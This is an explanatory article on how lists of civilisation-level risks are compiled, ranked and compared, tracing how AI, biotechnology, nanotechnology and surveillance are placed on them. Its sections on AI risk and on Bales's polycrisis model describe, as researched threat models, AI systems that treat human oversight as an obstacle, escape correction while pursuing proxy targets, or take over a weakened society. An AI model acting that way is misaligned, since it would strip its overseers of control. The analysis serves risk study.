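# How lists of civilisation-level risks are built and compared, and where they place AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and surveillance

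## What a civilisation-level risk list is and who makes them

A risk list, or risk inventory, is a published selection of dangers that could wreck or end civilisation. The Council for the Human Future, a campaigning group that the Australian science writer Julian Cribb co-founded, presented a list of ten in its *Roundtable on the Human Future* (2024) with the Club of Rome. One entry, "uncontrolled technologies", covers AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and universal surveillance. Other list-makers treat the four separately. The Global Challenges Foundation, which a Swedish financial analyst set up in 2012, gave AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology an entry each in its 2015 list of twelve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among sudden ways for humanity to go extinct. The Elders' *Intergenerational Call to Action*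 (2024) named AI and pandemics among four threats and left out nanotechnology and surveillance.

### How much harm counts

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event or process that seriously harms human well-being on a global scale. No precise definition is universally accepted, as the Global Challenges Foundation acknowledges in *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*, so each list-maker picks a harm threshold, the minimum damage a danger must be able to cause to be included. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets it as low as several million deaths. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) use a tenth of the world's population in *Hazards with Escalation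 Potential*, a briefing for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). They call that figure arbitrary and report that other researchers want at least a quarter, plus severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to distinguish these catastrophes from anything in history.

An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The wording derives from Bostrom's 2002 paper, where the test is whether recovery is possible. He classes a conventional world war as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from it. The U.S. Code (2022) defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for human extinction alone.

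Suppose a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and the survivors rebuild. That event would pass some of these tests and fail others. For scale, the table also includes COVID-19, for which Stauffer and colleagues give 6 to 20 million deaths.

| Definition | Threshold | COVID-19 | Pandemic killing a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order | Qualifies | Qualifies |
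| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage | On deaths alone, depends on the estimate | Qualifies |
| Global catastrophic risk, Stauffer and colleagues | A tenth of humanity | Fails | Just qualifies |
| Global catastrophic risk, higher proposal | A quarter of humanity, plus disruption of critical systems | Fails | Fails |
| Existential risk, Bostrom | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | Fails | Fails, if humanity recovers |
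| Existential risk, U.S. Code | Extinction | Fails | Fails |

Two thresholds can use the same number but count different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 1918 influenza as an example of a catastrophic risk, although it killed 1 to 5% of the world's people by ÓhÉigeartaigh's figures. The example makes sense only because the paper's threshold is a tenth of people affected, not killed.

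### Hazards, drivers and polycrises

A hazard is an event or process that can cause harm. It is only one ingredient of risk. Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Polycrisis*, write risk as a product:

$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

In their example of a bridge, a tornado is the hazard, the bridge's weakness against high wind is its vulnerability, and its exposure is low if tornadoes are rare where it stands. With a new virus, exposure would be how many people it can reach, and vulnerability would be how many of them lack immunity or a hospital bed. They note that in finance and business, "risk" usually means the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Most entries on the lists are hazards, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites work arguing that this focus on hazards led early research to neglect vulnerability and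 how one shock amplifies another.

A risk driver is a condition or process that makes other hazards more likely or worse. UNDRR's *Underlying disaster risk drivers* (2017) gives poverty, climate change and rapid urbanisation as examples, but also pandemics, which Stauffer and colleagues class as a hazard. This loose boundary matters for AI. Stauffer and colleagues treat AI as a driver because, they argue, a general-purpose technology can worsen wars, pandemics and cyberattacks, but in the same passage they say it also poses an existential risk of its own. AI's absence from a list of hazards therefore doesn't show that the list's makers think it harmless, since they may have put it among the drivers.

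"Polycrisis" means several interacting global crises whose joint harm exceeds the sum of the harms each would do alone. The financial crisis of 2008–09 is a standard case: financial stress combined with tight oil supplies and long-running strains in food production, causing bankruptcies, higher food prices and political unrest around the world. Mark and colleagues take their definition from the Cascade Institute, a research centre, which requires the crises to be causally entangled and not merely simultaneous. They also report the objection that people may be seeing connections between weakly related events, and that one crisis sometimes prompts cooperation that eases another. Cribb's statement for the Council defines polycrisis more loosely, as ten threats arriving together, and then asserts that they are intimately connected.

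### What the four technologies stand for

Two lists can both include "AI" and have little in common on the subject, because list-makers use the term for at least three dangers: misuse by people, accidents, and loss of control over systems more capable than their makers. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes to global catastrophe. Armed forces could use AI to fight more destructive wars, or to escalate by mistake. AI could advance other sciences, including bioscience, faster than anyone learns to govern them. Or developers could build an artificial general intelligence with superhuman planning ability and then lose control of it. He regards this last route as the one most directly linked to extinction, since a system with slightly wrong goals might treat human oversight as an obstacle and remake the environment without concern for its inhabitants. In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a machine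 that receives a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into a calculator to solve it. The AI entry in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) covers only military decision-making.

On these lists, biotechnology means engineered pathogens. Stauffer and colleagues report that engineered pandemics seem less likely than natural ones but potentially worse, because a designer could aim for faster spread, higher virulence or resistance to vaccines. Dangerous pathogens can also be made accidentally. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and instead created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh includes a newer worry, "mirror bacteria", which are synthetic organisms with molecules of the opposite handedness to those of all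 known life. They might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards them. Since a laboratory-made virus is both a disease and a technology, each list-maker has to decide where to put it.

Catastrophic-risk lists usually use "nanotechnology" to mean atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for high-throughput production at the atomic or molecular level. In everyday use, the word also covers the nanoscale particles that manufacturers already put into sunscreens and coatings, where the concern is toxicity. Bostrom pictured the mature form of atomically precise manufacturing as self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that could feed on organic matter and eat up the biosphere. He thought malicious release was a greater danger than an accident, because engineers could guard against accidents,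 for instance by making the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. More than twenty years later, ÓhÉigeartaigh still classes the technology as theorised but not developed. Some list-makers do not say which sense they mean. The Commission for the Human Future (2020), whose ten risks closely resemble the Council's, mentions nanotechnology without explanation in one sentence with plastics, robot killing machines and electromagnetic radiation.

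Surveillance differs from the other risks because watching people does not in itself kill them. People fear it because it could lead to lasting political control. The Commission for the Human Future points to facial recognition, data mining, AI and quantum computing as means of spying on populations and manipulating them. Whether that belongs on a list of civilisation-level risks depends on how long the control could last. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style regime of ten years as endurable, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. Neither a threshold in deaths nor the American statute's definition of existential risk would cover such a regime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful agency as separate aspects of an outcome, which makes it possible to describe a perfectly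 policed world that keeps its population and industry but permanently loses its agency.

### Who makes the lists

Polycrisis and sustainability groups write to mobilise people. The Commission addressed its ten risks to all nations and peoples and asked them to prepare a plan for survival. The Council wants an Earth System Treaty that ordinary citizens could sign alongside governments. The Club of Rome's *Call for world action on multiple threats* (2024) describes the aim of the 2024 roundtable as a common understanding of humanity's predicament. For that purpose, covering many risks matters more than ranking them, and both the Commission and the Council insist that the risks need solving together. The Global Challenges Foundation is close to these groups but has a particular interest in international institutions, which its definition reflects. Its statement to the roundtable defines a global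 catastrophic risk as one against which no state can protect its inhabitants by acting alone. This definition excludes any danger that a single government could handle, however many people it threatened.

Existential-risk researchers, many of them academics, try to work out which dangers could end humanity's prospects and how likely each one is. ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote his review for scholars and decision-makers who must decide how much weight to give extinction and where to direct effort. Some in the field, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, justify this concern with longtermism, the view that the lives and achievements of future generations carry great moral value. On this view, a small chance of extinction can outweigh a near-certain but recoverable disaster. Critics say the focus on hypothetical future people draws attention away from catastrophes already under way, especially among marginalised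 and indigenous peoples.

Survey publishers collect opinions from large panels and publish the combined results. The best known is the World Economic Forum, which hosts the Davos meetings. Its annual report for executives and officials ranks risks by severity score, which is based on how bad respondents think the impact would be and does not include probability.

Governments and international bodies make lists so that officials can prepare. A 2022 American law instructs the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and to report to committees of Congress every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, the report must include a comprehensive list of threats, even very unlikely ones. RAND (2024), a research organisation, produced a risk assessment to help the federal government with this task. The law also gives examples, which are much like the Council's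 but meant for a different audience: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and, as a single item, threats from "emerging technologies".

### Lists, rankings and probabilities

An unranked list identifies risks without comparing them, so numbering the entries can mislead readers. Hunter and Hewson (2020) numbered the Commission's risks but told readers that none took priority over another.

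An ordinal ranking puts risks in order but does not show how far apart they are. Bostrom placed the misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and an engineered biological agent fifth, and offered the order as a basis for discussion. His order leaves open whether he thought nanotechnology was twice or a hundred times as likely as an engineered biological agent to cause extinction. A risk's position also depends on what the ranking measures. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity would rank near the top by severity but near the bottom by probability, since ÓhÉigeartaigh reports odds of 1 in 120,000 that one wider than a kilometre will strike in the coming century.

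Probabilities show how much the risks on a list differ in size. Ord's estimates for the coming century are one in ten for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals do not match human ones, and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. The first is three times the second, but Ord claims to be right only to within a factor of ten, so the difference is smaller than the margin of error he allows for each estimate.

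### Five steps behind every list

Whoever makes a risk list has to gather candidates, filter, group and score them, and eventually revise the result. Stauffer and colleagues published how they did most of this. They started with a United Nations catalogue of 302 hazards, ranging from floods to pesticides, and asked specialists which ones could escalate into a global catastrophe. Using 254 responses, they scored each hazard by the share of respondents who said yes. They discarded hazards with fewer than five answers and kept the ten with the highest scores, which fell into geological, biological, technological and social groups. All 26 respondents who judged international armed conflict thought it could escalate into a global catastrophe, compared with 38 of the 77 (49%) who judged flash floods.

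Such a score measures consensus rather than danger, and it covers only hazards already in the catalogue. Harmful algal blooms were among the ten, but AI could not be, because the catalogue had no entry for it. Respondents pointed out the gap, and the authors added AI and climate change as drivers alongside the ten. UNDRR has since revised the catalogue, and its page for the *Hazard definition and classification review* (2021) announces a new version as of June 2025.

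The Council's statement lists ten threats without explaining how they were chosen, but someone decided that chemical pollution deserved its own entry and nanotechnology did not. Such decisions also affect how people read other lists. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report covers five risks: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. In *The greatest danger is not war*, a March 2026 column in Pearls and Irritations, Cribb complained that the report omits at least five of the Council's ten threats, and named overconsumption, poisoning, overpopulation, pandemic disease and disinformation. He did not name uncontrolled technologies, presumably because he thought the entry on military AI covered them, although neither nanotechnology nor surveillance has an entry among the foundation's five.

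## Polycrisis lists and their entry for uncontrolled technologies

Julian Cribb drew up the Council's list before the Council existed, for his book *Surviving the 21st Century*, which its publisher, Springer, announced in *Can humanity survive the 21st century?* (2016). The ten threats were ecological collapse, resource depletion, weapons of mass destruction, climate change, global poisoning, food crises, the overexpansion of population and cities, pandemic disease, dangerous new technologies and self-delusion. Later versions change the order and wording but cover the same ten subjects.

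The Commission for the Human Future took up the list in 2020. Hunter and Hewson recount that the commission formed in 2019 out of discussions among emeritus academics at the Australian National University, and that its first roundtable brought together more than 40 academics, thinkers and policy leaders. They met online in March 2020. Five editors, including Cribb, wrote up the results and referred readers to Cribb's book for a detailed description of the ten risks. A professor of AI and a biosecurity specialist contributed, but most of the other participants worked on health, ecology, climate or public policy. Because Cribb had drawn up the list before the roundtable discussed it, the participants' names are weak evidence that each of them would have picked these ten threats.

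In July 2024 Cribb presented the ten threats for the Council at an online roundtable with the Club of Rome and about two dozen organisations took part. The resulting document, *A World Call to Action* (2024), contains a joint summary and statements from the participants. The ten threats appear in Cribb's statement. The summary has a different list, which includes failing healthcare systems and the retreat from democracy, but only one of the four technologies, AI. The Club of Rome's own statement covers climate change, biodiversity loss, poverty, inequality and geopolitical instability, but no technologies. The Climate Foundation's statement is closer to Cribb's and includes human-induced plagues and conquest by means of AI and autonomous weapons. The entries for nanotechnology and universal surveillance came from Cribb and the Council, and the roundtable as a whole did not endorse them.

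### How the technology entry changed

Cribb has restated the list in *Existential Emergency* (2023), the opening chapter of his book *How to Fix a Broken Planet*; in a 2025 conference address, *Tackling the Earth Emergency*; and in *Ten threats, one emergency*, a December 2025 column for Pearls and Irritations. The examples he gives under technology differ each time.

| Version | Examples in the technology entry |
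|---|---|
| Commission, 2020 | Chemical pollutants, radioactive substances, plastics, AI, robot killing machines, biotechnology, nanotechnology, electromagnetic radiation; also facial recognition, data mining and quantum computing |
| Cribb, 2023 | AI, killer robots, universal surveillance, biological and nanoscale sciences |
| Club of Rome and Council for the Human Future, 2024 (Cribb's statement) | AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology, universal surveillance |
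| Cribb, 2025 address | AI, biotechnology, global surveillance, "nanopollution" |
| Pearls and Irritations, December 2025 | AI, global surveillance, robot killers, "nanopollution", man-made viruses, geoengineering |

The Commission stopped listing electromagnetic radiation after 2020. It had described this radiation as new to the Earth system, presumably meaning emissions from human devices, since sunlight is also electromagnetic radiation, but it did not explain how such emissions could threaten civilisation. The Commission first used the phrase "universal surveillance" in 2023, a year before the roundtable, though it had already complained about facial recognition and data mining. It moved killer robots to the nuclear weapons entry in 2024 and had moved them back to the technology entry by the end of 2025.

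The term "nanopollution", which replaced "nanotechnology", suggests the nanoscale particles already in use rather than atomically precise manufacturing. If that reading is right, the latest version of the list no longer contains nanotechnology in the sense that existential-risk researchers usually mean, and what remains overlaps with the separate entry on global poisoning. Man-made viruses create a similar overlap, since the December 2025 column lists them as an example of uncontrolled technology and the entry on pandemics also includes a warning about scientists who create deadly new viruses.

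Geoengineering is the newest of Cribb's examples of a threat, added in 2025. Its inclusion is awkward because some of his partners had proposed it as a remedy the year before. The joint summary of 2024 asked readers to consider direct cooling of the climate, and one participant, the Global EverGreening Alliance, thought the world would probably need it.

The technologies in this entry are linked by poor oversight. The Commission wrote that society did not adequately oversee any of them, that most brought real benefits, and that all could make other risks worse if misused. In response, Cribb proposed a World Technology Commission in 2024 and, in 2025, a Technology Convention to oversee AI, biotechnology and other fields. The Council for the Human Future has also used the heading "uncontrollable technologies", but that wording conflicts with its own proposals, since nobody can usefully oversee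 something that is beyond control. "Uncontrolled" is the better word, though Cribb overstates the point when he writes in Pearls and Irritations that these technologies have no regulation at all. A widely ratified treaty prohibits biological weapons, and the Commission itself had cited it as a model for banning nuclear ones.

### What qualifies a threat for the list

The Commission defined a catastrophic risk as one that "menaces human civilization in general", and an existential risk as one that could extinguish the human species. Neither definition includes a number of deaths, a probability or a period of time, so borderline cases are hard to settle. Chemical pollution, for example, kills 13.7 million people a year according to Cribb, which is more than the ten million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković proposed as the threshold for a global catastrophe. Civilisation has kept functioning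 despite these deaths, and the Commission offers no test for deciding whether they menace it. The Commission also calls the same ten risks "catastrophic" in some places and "existential" in others, so the distinction has little effect on how it classifies them.

Three further criteria are easier to see in the choice of entries than in any stated rule. One is that humans must have caused the threat. When a reader of Cribb's blog suggested adding solar storms, giant volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, Cribb replied that his ten threats were all self-inflicted, and that people could do little about asteroids or supervolcanoes. These are separate reasons, because people may be able to prepare for a disaster they did not cause.

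Another criterion is that the threat must already be under way. Cribb writes that the ten threats are arriving together now, and the joint summary of 2024 describes the crisis as already here. This criterion suits global warming and soil loss better than technology, because the worst outcomes that researchers associate with AI and biotechnology have not happened. The Commission's examples of harm from AI were therefore close to the present: fake news about the climate, manipulated elections, a widening digital divide, and new military uses that lower the threshold for firing nuclear weapons. By 2025 Cribb was warning that the technologies in this entry could cause extinction, but he did not describe how.

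The remaining criterion is that each threat must belong to the same web of causes. Cribb attributes all ten threats to overpopulation, overconsumption, overpollution and money, so overpopulation is both a threat and a cause. Self-delusion also acts as both. In an interview with Geoffrey Holland, Cribb introduced ten risks, named nine, and added that a human capacity for self-delusion assisted them, which makes it more a driver of risk than a hazard. The four shared causes fit technology least well. Money plausibly explains why companies race to build more powerful AI, but population growth has no obvious part in it.

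These criteria produce a very different list from those of existential-risk researchers, who usually exclude pollution and population. The Council can also include four technologies without estimating how much harm any of them would do, because a technology qualifies if it is human-made, already spreading and connected to everything else.

### Does connection rule out ranking?

Cribb bases his case against ranking on two principles, which he set out on his blog in 2021: the solution to one risk must not make any other worse, and humanity cannot solve the risks one at a time or "according to some arbitrary priority", because they are all connected. Hunter and Hewson make the same case for the Commission and add that the risks share basic causes.

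The rule about side effects is sound. In Cribb's example, burning more fossil fuel to grow more food would damage the climate on which farming depends. But the rule only limits which solutions are acceptable. It doesn't determine which problem deserves the most effort, so people can follow it and still put the most urgent problems first.

A small invented example shows what connection does to a ranking. Suppose that threats A, B and C would do 25, 20 and 5 units of harm on their own. Suppose also that C aggravates each of the others, adding 25 units through its link with A and 25 through its link with B. Total harm is then 100. If $h_i$ is the harm that threat $i$ does alone and $c_{ij}$ is the extra harm from its link with threat $j$, then removing threat $i$ avoids

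$$h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$$

| Threat | Harm alone | Extra harm through links | Harm avoided by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 55 |

C is the smallest of the three threats when judged alone, but the largest when judged by what removing it would achieve. Connections between threats are therefore a good reason to distrust a ranking that treats each one in isolation. This matters for technology because the Commission's main criticism of AI and the other technologies was that they could make other risks worse. The threats are still unequal, but the links prevent the total from being divided into shares, since the last column counts every link twice and so adds up to 150.

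Links can also reduce harm, in which case $c_{ij}$ is negative. Hunter and Hewson note that the response to COVID-19 cut carbon pollution but increased discussion of facial recognition and the use of personal data. One crisis therefore had opposite effects on two other entries in the list. Deciding where to spend money requires knowing the direction and size of each effect, as well as which threats interact.

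In practice, the Commission treated some of its ten risks as more serious than others. It called nuclear weapons the greatest immediate threat to human health and welfare, and named nuclear weapons and climate change as the two greatest threats to civilisation. Hunter and Hewson allow that a risk on the list might be merely "significant", catastrophic, or capable of extinguishing the species, which amounts to a rough scale of severity. In 2021, Cribb put the abolition of nuclear weapons first among his ten most critical actions, reasonably arguing that solving other risks is pointless if we destroy the planet.

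Technology received little attention in these unofficial rankings. Cribb's ten actions of 2021 included a ban on dangerous scientific experiments to prevent pandemics, but nothing on AI, nanotechnology or surveillance. The ten headline solutions in his 2023 chapter also omitted these, although he promised a fuller treatment of each threat later in the book. His statement to the 2024 roundtable did propose oversight of technology itself. The long absence of a headline solution for one of the ten threats is hard to reconcile with the claim that all ten must be solved together.

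A simpler reason for the lack of a ranking is that there was apparently no assessment to base one on. When the same blog reader asked whether anyone had assessed the risks separately and in combination, Cribb answered that he did not believe anybody had. The Commission urged governments to carry out all-hazard risk assessments covering its ten risks and the scale of their likely impacts, which would provide the material for a ranking.

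Other list-makers treat threats as connected and still rank them. In 2026 a commission of 37 scientists published an assessment of 17 threats to human health and survival up to 2100. Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, stressed that the threats were closely interlinked. According to Gazzetta's *17 κίνδυνοι απειλούν το μέλλον μας μέχρι το 2100*, a Greek news report, the commission nevertheless arranged them in a pyramid, with nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI at the top as the only two that could cause extinction. The other fifteen, according to Business Today's *Humanity's 2100 survival warning*, include naturally occurring pandemics and climate change as well as smoking, obesity and high blood pressure. The commission's order can be disputed, but planners would still need to distinguish between threats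 as different in scale as nuclear war and high blood pressure.

### Stresses, triggers and crises

Cribb asserts that his ten threats are connected, and researchers who study polycrisis try to explain how such connections work. In 2024, Michael Lawrence of the Cascade Institute and colleagues proposed a causal model that separates slow stresses from sudden triggers. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. A system such as the world's food supply can be pictured as a ball resting in a valley. Stresses gradually destabilise the system, for instance by making the valley shallower. A trigger is an event that pushes the ball up the side. The system is in crisis when the ball is about to roll over the ridge into a different valley, from which it may not easily return.

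The food supply illustrates each part. Production has come to depend on a few staple grains, companies and exporting countries, which is a slow stress. The failure of one important supplier could be a trigger. Governments may then restrict exports to protect their own people, and Arnscheidt and colleagues report that such restrictions usually drive world prices higher still. Stresses, triggers and crises in one system can affect those in another, so high food prices might destabilise an already weak government.

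In an older account, the "synchronous failure" framework, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2015) distinguish three patterns by which global crises develop. Pressure can build for a long time before a sudden break, several stresses can strike at once, or a failure in one place can cascade through a network. They argue that the growing scale of human activity, greater connectivity and declining diversity favour all three patterns.

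The stress-and-trigger distinction divides the Council's technology entry. The gradual spread of AI through economies and armed forces would count as a stress, and the escape of an engineered virus would count as a trigger. Surveillance fits neither role well, because the model was built to explain how systems break down, and the political danger of surveillance is that it could keep an oppressive system in place. In the picture of the valley, this means making a bad valley deeper.

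### One global risk with many contributors

Arnscheidt and colleagues connect this work on crises with research on global catastrophe, for which they use the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold. Several of them work at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and ÓhÉigeartaigh is a co-author. Their framework starts from hazards and vulnerabilities, and adds amplification and latent risk. Amplification makes the eventual damage much larger than the direct impact. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change.

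In March 2021 a single ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade, which was a small example of amplification. A much worse case would be a nuclear war whose smoke cooled the planet and caused starvation far from any explosion. One suggestion is that amplification could turn AI into a catastrophe well before anyone builds an artificial general intelligence, through economic and social disruption or interaction with biological and nuclear dangers.

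They also treat technology as a vulnerability. They identify interconnection, the loss of diversity, and reliance on advanced technology that no single person fully understands as three trends that have made the world more fragile to large shocks. Each trend has benefits, and interconnection protects against small shocks. They illustrate the trade-off with a borrowed thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes any one of them much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do. On this view, a technology can endanger people by working well, because they come to depend on it and lose the older methods they would need if it failed. The Council's entry covers misuse and missing regulation but not this kind of dependence.

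The framework also weakens Cribb's reason for omitting natural hazards. People cannot prevent a volcanic eruption, but they create much of the risk by deciding where to put ports, cables and shipping routes. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite work showing that clustering such infrastructure near volcanic centres greatly increases the risk even from smaller eruptions.

Their example of latent risk is geoengineering. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if a war or an economic collapse suddenly stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very fast. The danger would stay hidden as long as nothing disrupted the spraying. Cribb's column gives no definite mechanism for his newest example, but this account does.

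Arnscheidt and colleagues take a position close to the Council's, suggesting as a rule of thumb that humanity faces global catastrophic *risk* and not separate *risks*. On their view, the items on a typical list all contribute to a single overall danger, though they do not conclude that the contributors matter equally. They recommend looking for leverage points, where a well-chosen intervention would have an outsized effect, and give control over access to computing power as an example for AI. This is a form of prioritising, and it is worthwhile because the threats are connected.

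They also give a better argument than Cribb's against confident rankings. They argue that the global system is so complex that experts cannot agree on the full set of possible outcomes, let alone on how likely each one is. If so, nobody knows enough to rank the threats precisely. But this argument rests on a lack of knowledge, so better evidence could weaken it. They themselves recommend structured methods for collecting expert judgement under these conditions.

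As its authors acknowledge, the framework is not a complete causal model, and talk of a "global system" can hide the fact that particular people and companies create particular hazards. They also observe that research on how crises emerge has mostly dealt with climate change, with much less attention to nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced AI. Understanding how AI would behave in a polycrisis therefore requires a more specific account.

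### Bales's model of an AI polycrisis

A threat model is a systematic study of one way something could go wrong. The best-known one for AI involves a system that seeks power and takes control from humans. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales asks whether a collection of more ordinary harms could also end in existential catastrophe.

Bales excludes the most dramatic scenarios. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world in the coming decades, that change is fast but slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and that nobody builds an AI agent with limitless ambitions, such as the hypothetical machine that conquers the world to make paperclips. He does assume that AI becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, research and armed forces. He does not argue for these assumptions, but thinks them plausible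 enough to make the resulting future worth studying.

The model consists of three claims. The one he calls HARMS is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of damage. Some come from people misusing AI for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, and help with biological and other weapons. Others need no malicious user. AI systems in hospitals or power grids could fail. Automation could lower wages or raise unemployment, at least for a time. Wealth and power could concentrate among the technology's owners and in the few countries that lead its development. The claim holds if enough of these harms happen, even if some don't.

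INTERACTION is the claim that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. Writing $H$ for the amount of harm and $f_1$ to $f_n$ for the separate factors, the claim is

$$H(f_1, f_2, \ldots, f_n) \gg H(f_1) + H(f_2) + \cdots + H(f_n)$$

Bales argues for this on the general ground that some harms damage society's ability to deal with all the others. He does not go pair by pair, showing for example that a cyberattack might release the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Rising inequality and unemployment can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies can use up money, staff and patience, as COVID-19 did in Britain's health service. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities may not notice the damage, or may have little reason to repair it. Disinformation can prevent a society from agreeing on what its problems are.

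Some of these effects could reinforce themselves. In one of his examples, disinformation disrupts the economy and raises unemployment, the unemployed become alienated, and alienation makes them more receptive to disinformation. Such a loop is less dangerous if each round is weaker than the one before, and it soon ends if the effect shrinks quickly.

The last claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three routes. First, power could become so concentrated that dictators, monopolies or a few states keep it indefinitely, with the help of surveillance and automated armies. Second, people could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because anyone who refused would lose out to competitors. Those systems might then pursue measurable targets such as gross domestic product at the expense of human well-being, with nobody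 able to correct them. The third route is an AI takeover, which he thinks more plausible in a society that polycrisis has already weakened. An AI system would need less ability to seize control if people had already given it most of the power, and a divided society would be slower to resist.

By this stage Bales has dropped some of his opening assumptions, since extreme concentration of power is incompatible with a world of many competing actors. He acknowledges this, explaining that the assumptions describe only where the process starts. A related tension is that the harms interact because states become too weak to cope, while a lasting dictatorship needs a very strong state. Bales answers that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or that weakness could come first and open the way for a coup. Both are possible, but each requires one more thing to go wrong.

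The model is also deliberately one-sided. Bales sets aside the possibility that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers, and mentions only in passing that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation and so reduce other harms. This is legitimate in a study of how things could fail, and he compares his method to NASA's analysis of how a space mission could fail, but this method cannot show how likely failure is. He also defines CATASTROPHE loosely enough to be true even if a single harm would have caused the disaster without the others, although he concentrates on cases in which the interactions matter.

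Bales concludes that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve further evaluation. He does not claim that it is more likely than not, and he says that he has not established a need for measures against it. He gives no probabilities. All three of his claims must hold, so a reader who gave each one an even chance, assuming that the earlier ones were true, would arrive at one in eight. That figure would apply only within the kind of future Bales assumes at the start.

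Even so, the model gives the Council's technology entry a firmer basis than a shared lack of regulation. In the model, AI makes surveillance and biological weapons cheaper or easier, which is a causal reason to consider three of the four technologies together. The model does not include nanotechnology. Although everything in the model interacts, Bales still sets priorities. He conjectures that, if the danger proves serious, the most useful efforts may be to limit the concentration of power and to protect society's capacity to think and act together.

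## How candidate risks are gathered and filtered

Unlike Cribb, who lists ten threats, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong explain most of their choices in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), including the risks they rejected. Pamlin managed the project at the Global Challenges Foundation. Armstrong was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed.

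Pamlin and Armstrong were looking for risks with "infinite impact", meaning either the end of human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. Since hardly any event would do that directly, they set the threshold at damage large enough to start a chain of events that could end that way. Experts suggested a provisional threshold of two billion people dying fairly quickly, which was more than a quarter of the world's population at the time. But when they explain why they left risks out, Pamlin and Armstrong use two billion people "negatively affected", a much lower threshold because people can be affected without dying.

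### The six steps of the 2015 selection

The work began with a literature search led by Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. A good search term was hard to find. "Existential risk" has another meaning in business, and few researchers used it in the relevant sense unless they were drawing on Bostrom. Searching for "human extinction" returned work on memory, where extinction is the fading of a learned response. "Global catastrophe" worked better because researchers in many fields used it for roughly the same thing. The team also found more studies by following the references in leading ones, a method called snowballing, and collected 178 books and reports in total.

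Within this literature they found 40 publications that discussed at least three global risks. They obtained 22 of these and added ten annual reports by the World Economic Forum, which they counted as one source. They then recorded every risk each publication mentioned. They counted mentions broadly, so a passage about nuclear weapons in general counted as a mention of nuclear war. This produced 34 candidates, some of which are listed here with what happened to each.

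| Candidate | Sources mentioning it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 21 | Own entry |
| Nuclear war | 18 | Own entry |
| Pandemic | 17 | Own entry |
| Biodiversity loss | 15 | Part of other entries |
| Genetic engineering | 13 | Own entry, as synthetic biology |
| Nanotechnology | 13 | Own entry |
| Resource depletion | 13 | Part of other entries |
| AI | 11 | Own entry |
| Chemical pollution | 11 | Out |
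| Astronomical explosion | 8 | Out |
| System failure | 7 | Own entry, as global system collapse |
| Unknown | 1 | Own entry, as unknown consequences |

The number of mentions did not by itself determine which risks were given a separate entry. AI and chemical pollution had eleven mentions each, and biodiversity loss and resource depletion each had more, but AI is the only one of the four with its own entry.

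In the second step, Pamlin and Armstrong kept only literature with some estimate of impact that indicated it could be infinite. In the third, they kept only risks whose probability or impact people can change. They included asteroids and supervolcanoes because, in their view, human decisions can alter how much damage either event does, though not currently its probability.

The team then compared the risks found in the literature with the priorities of leading organisations, to catch any the literature had missed. It listed 180 organisations, using the literature, a directory kept by Baum's institute and the organisations' references to one another, then narrowed them to 19 that looked influential and worked on several risks. Climate change and nuclear war were the most common priorities, with 13 organisations each. Seven worked on nanotechnology and five on AI. Most of the organisations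 did not explain how they had chosen their subjects.

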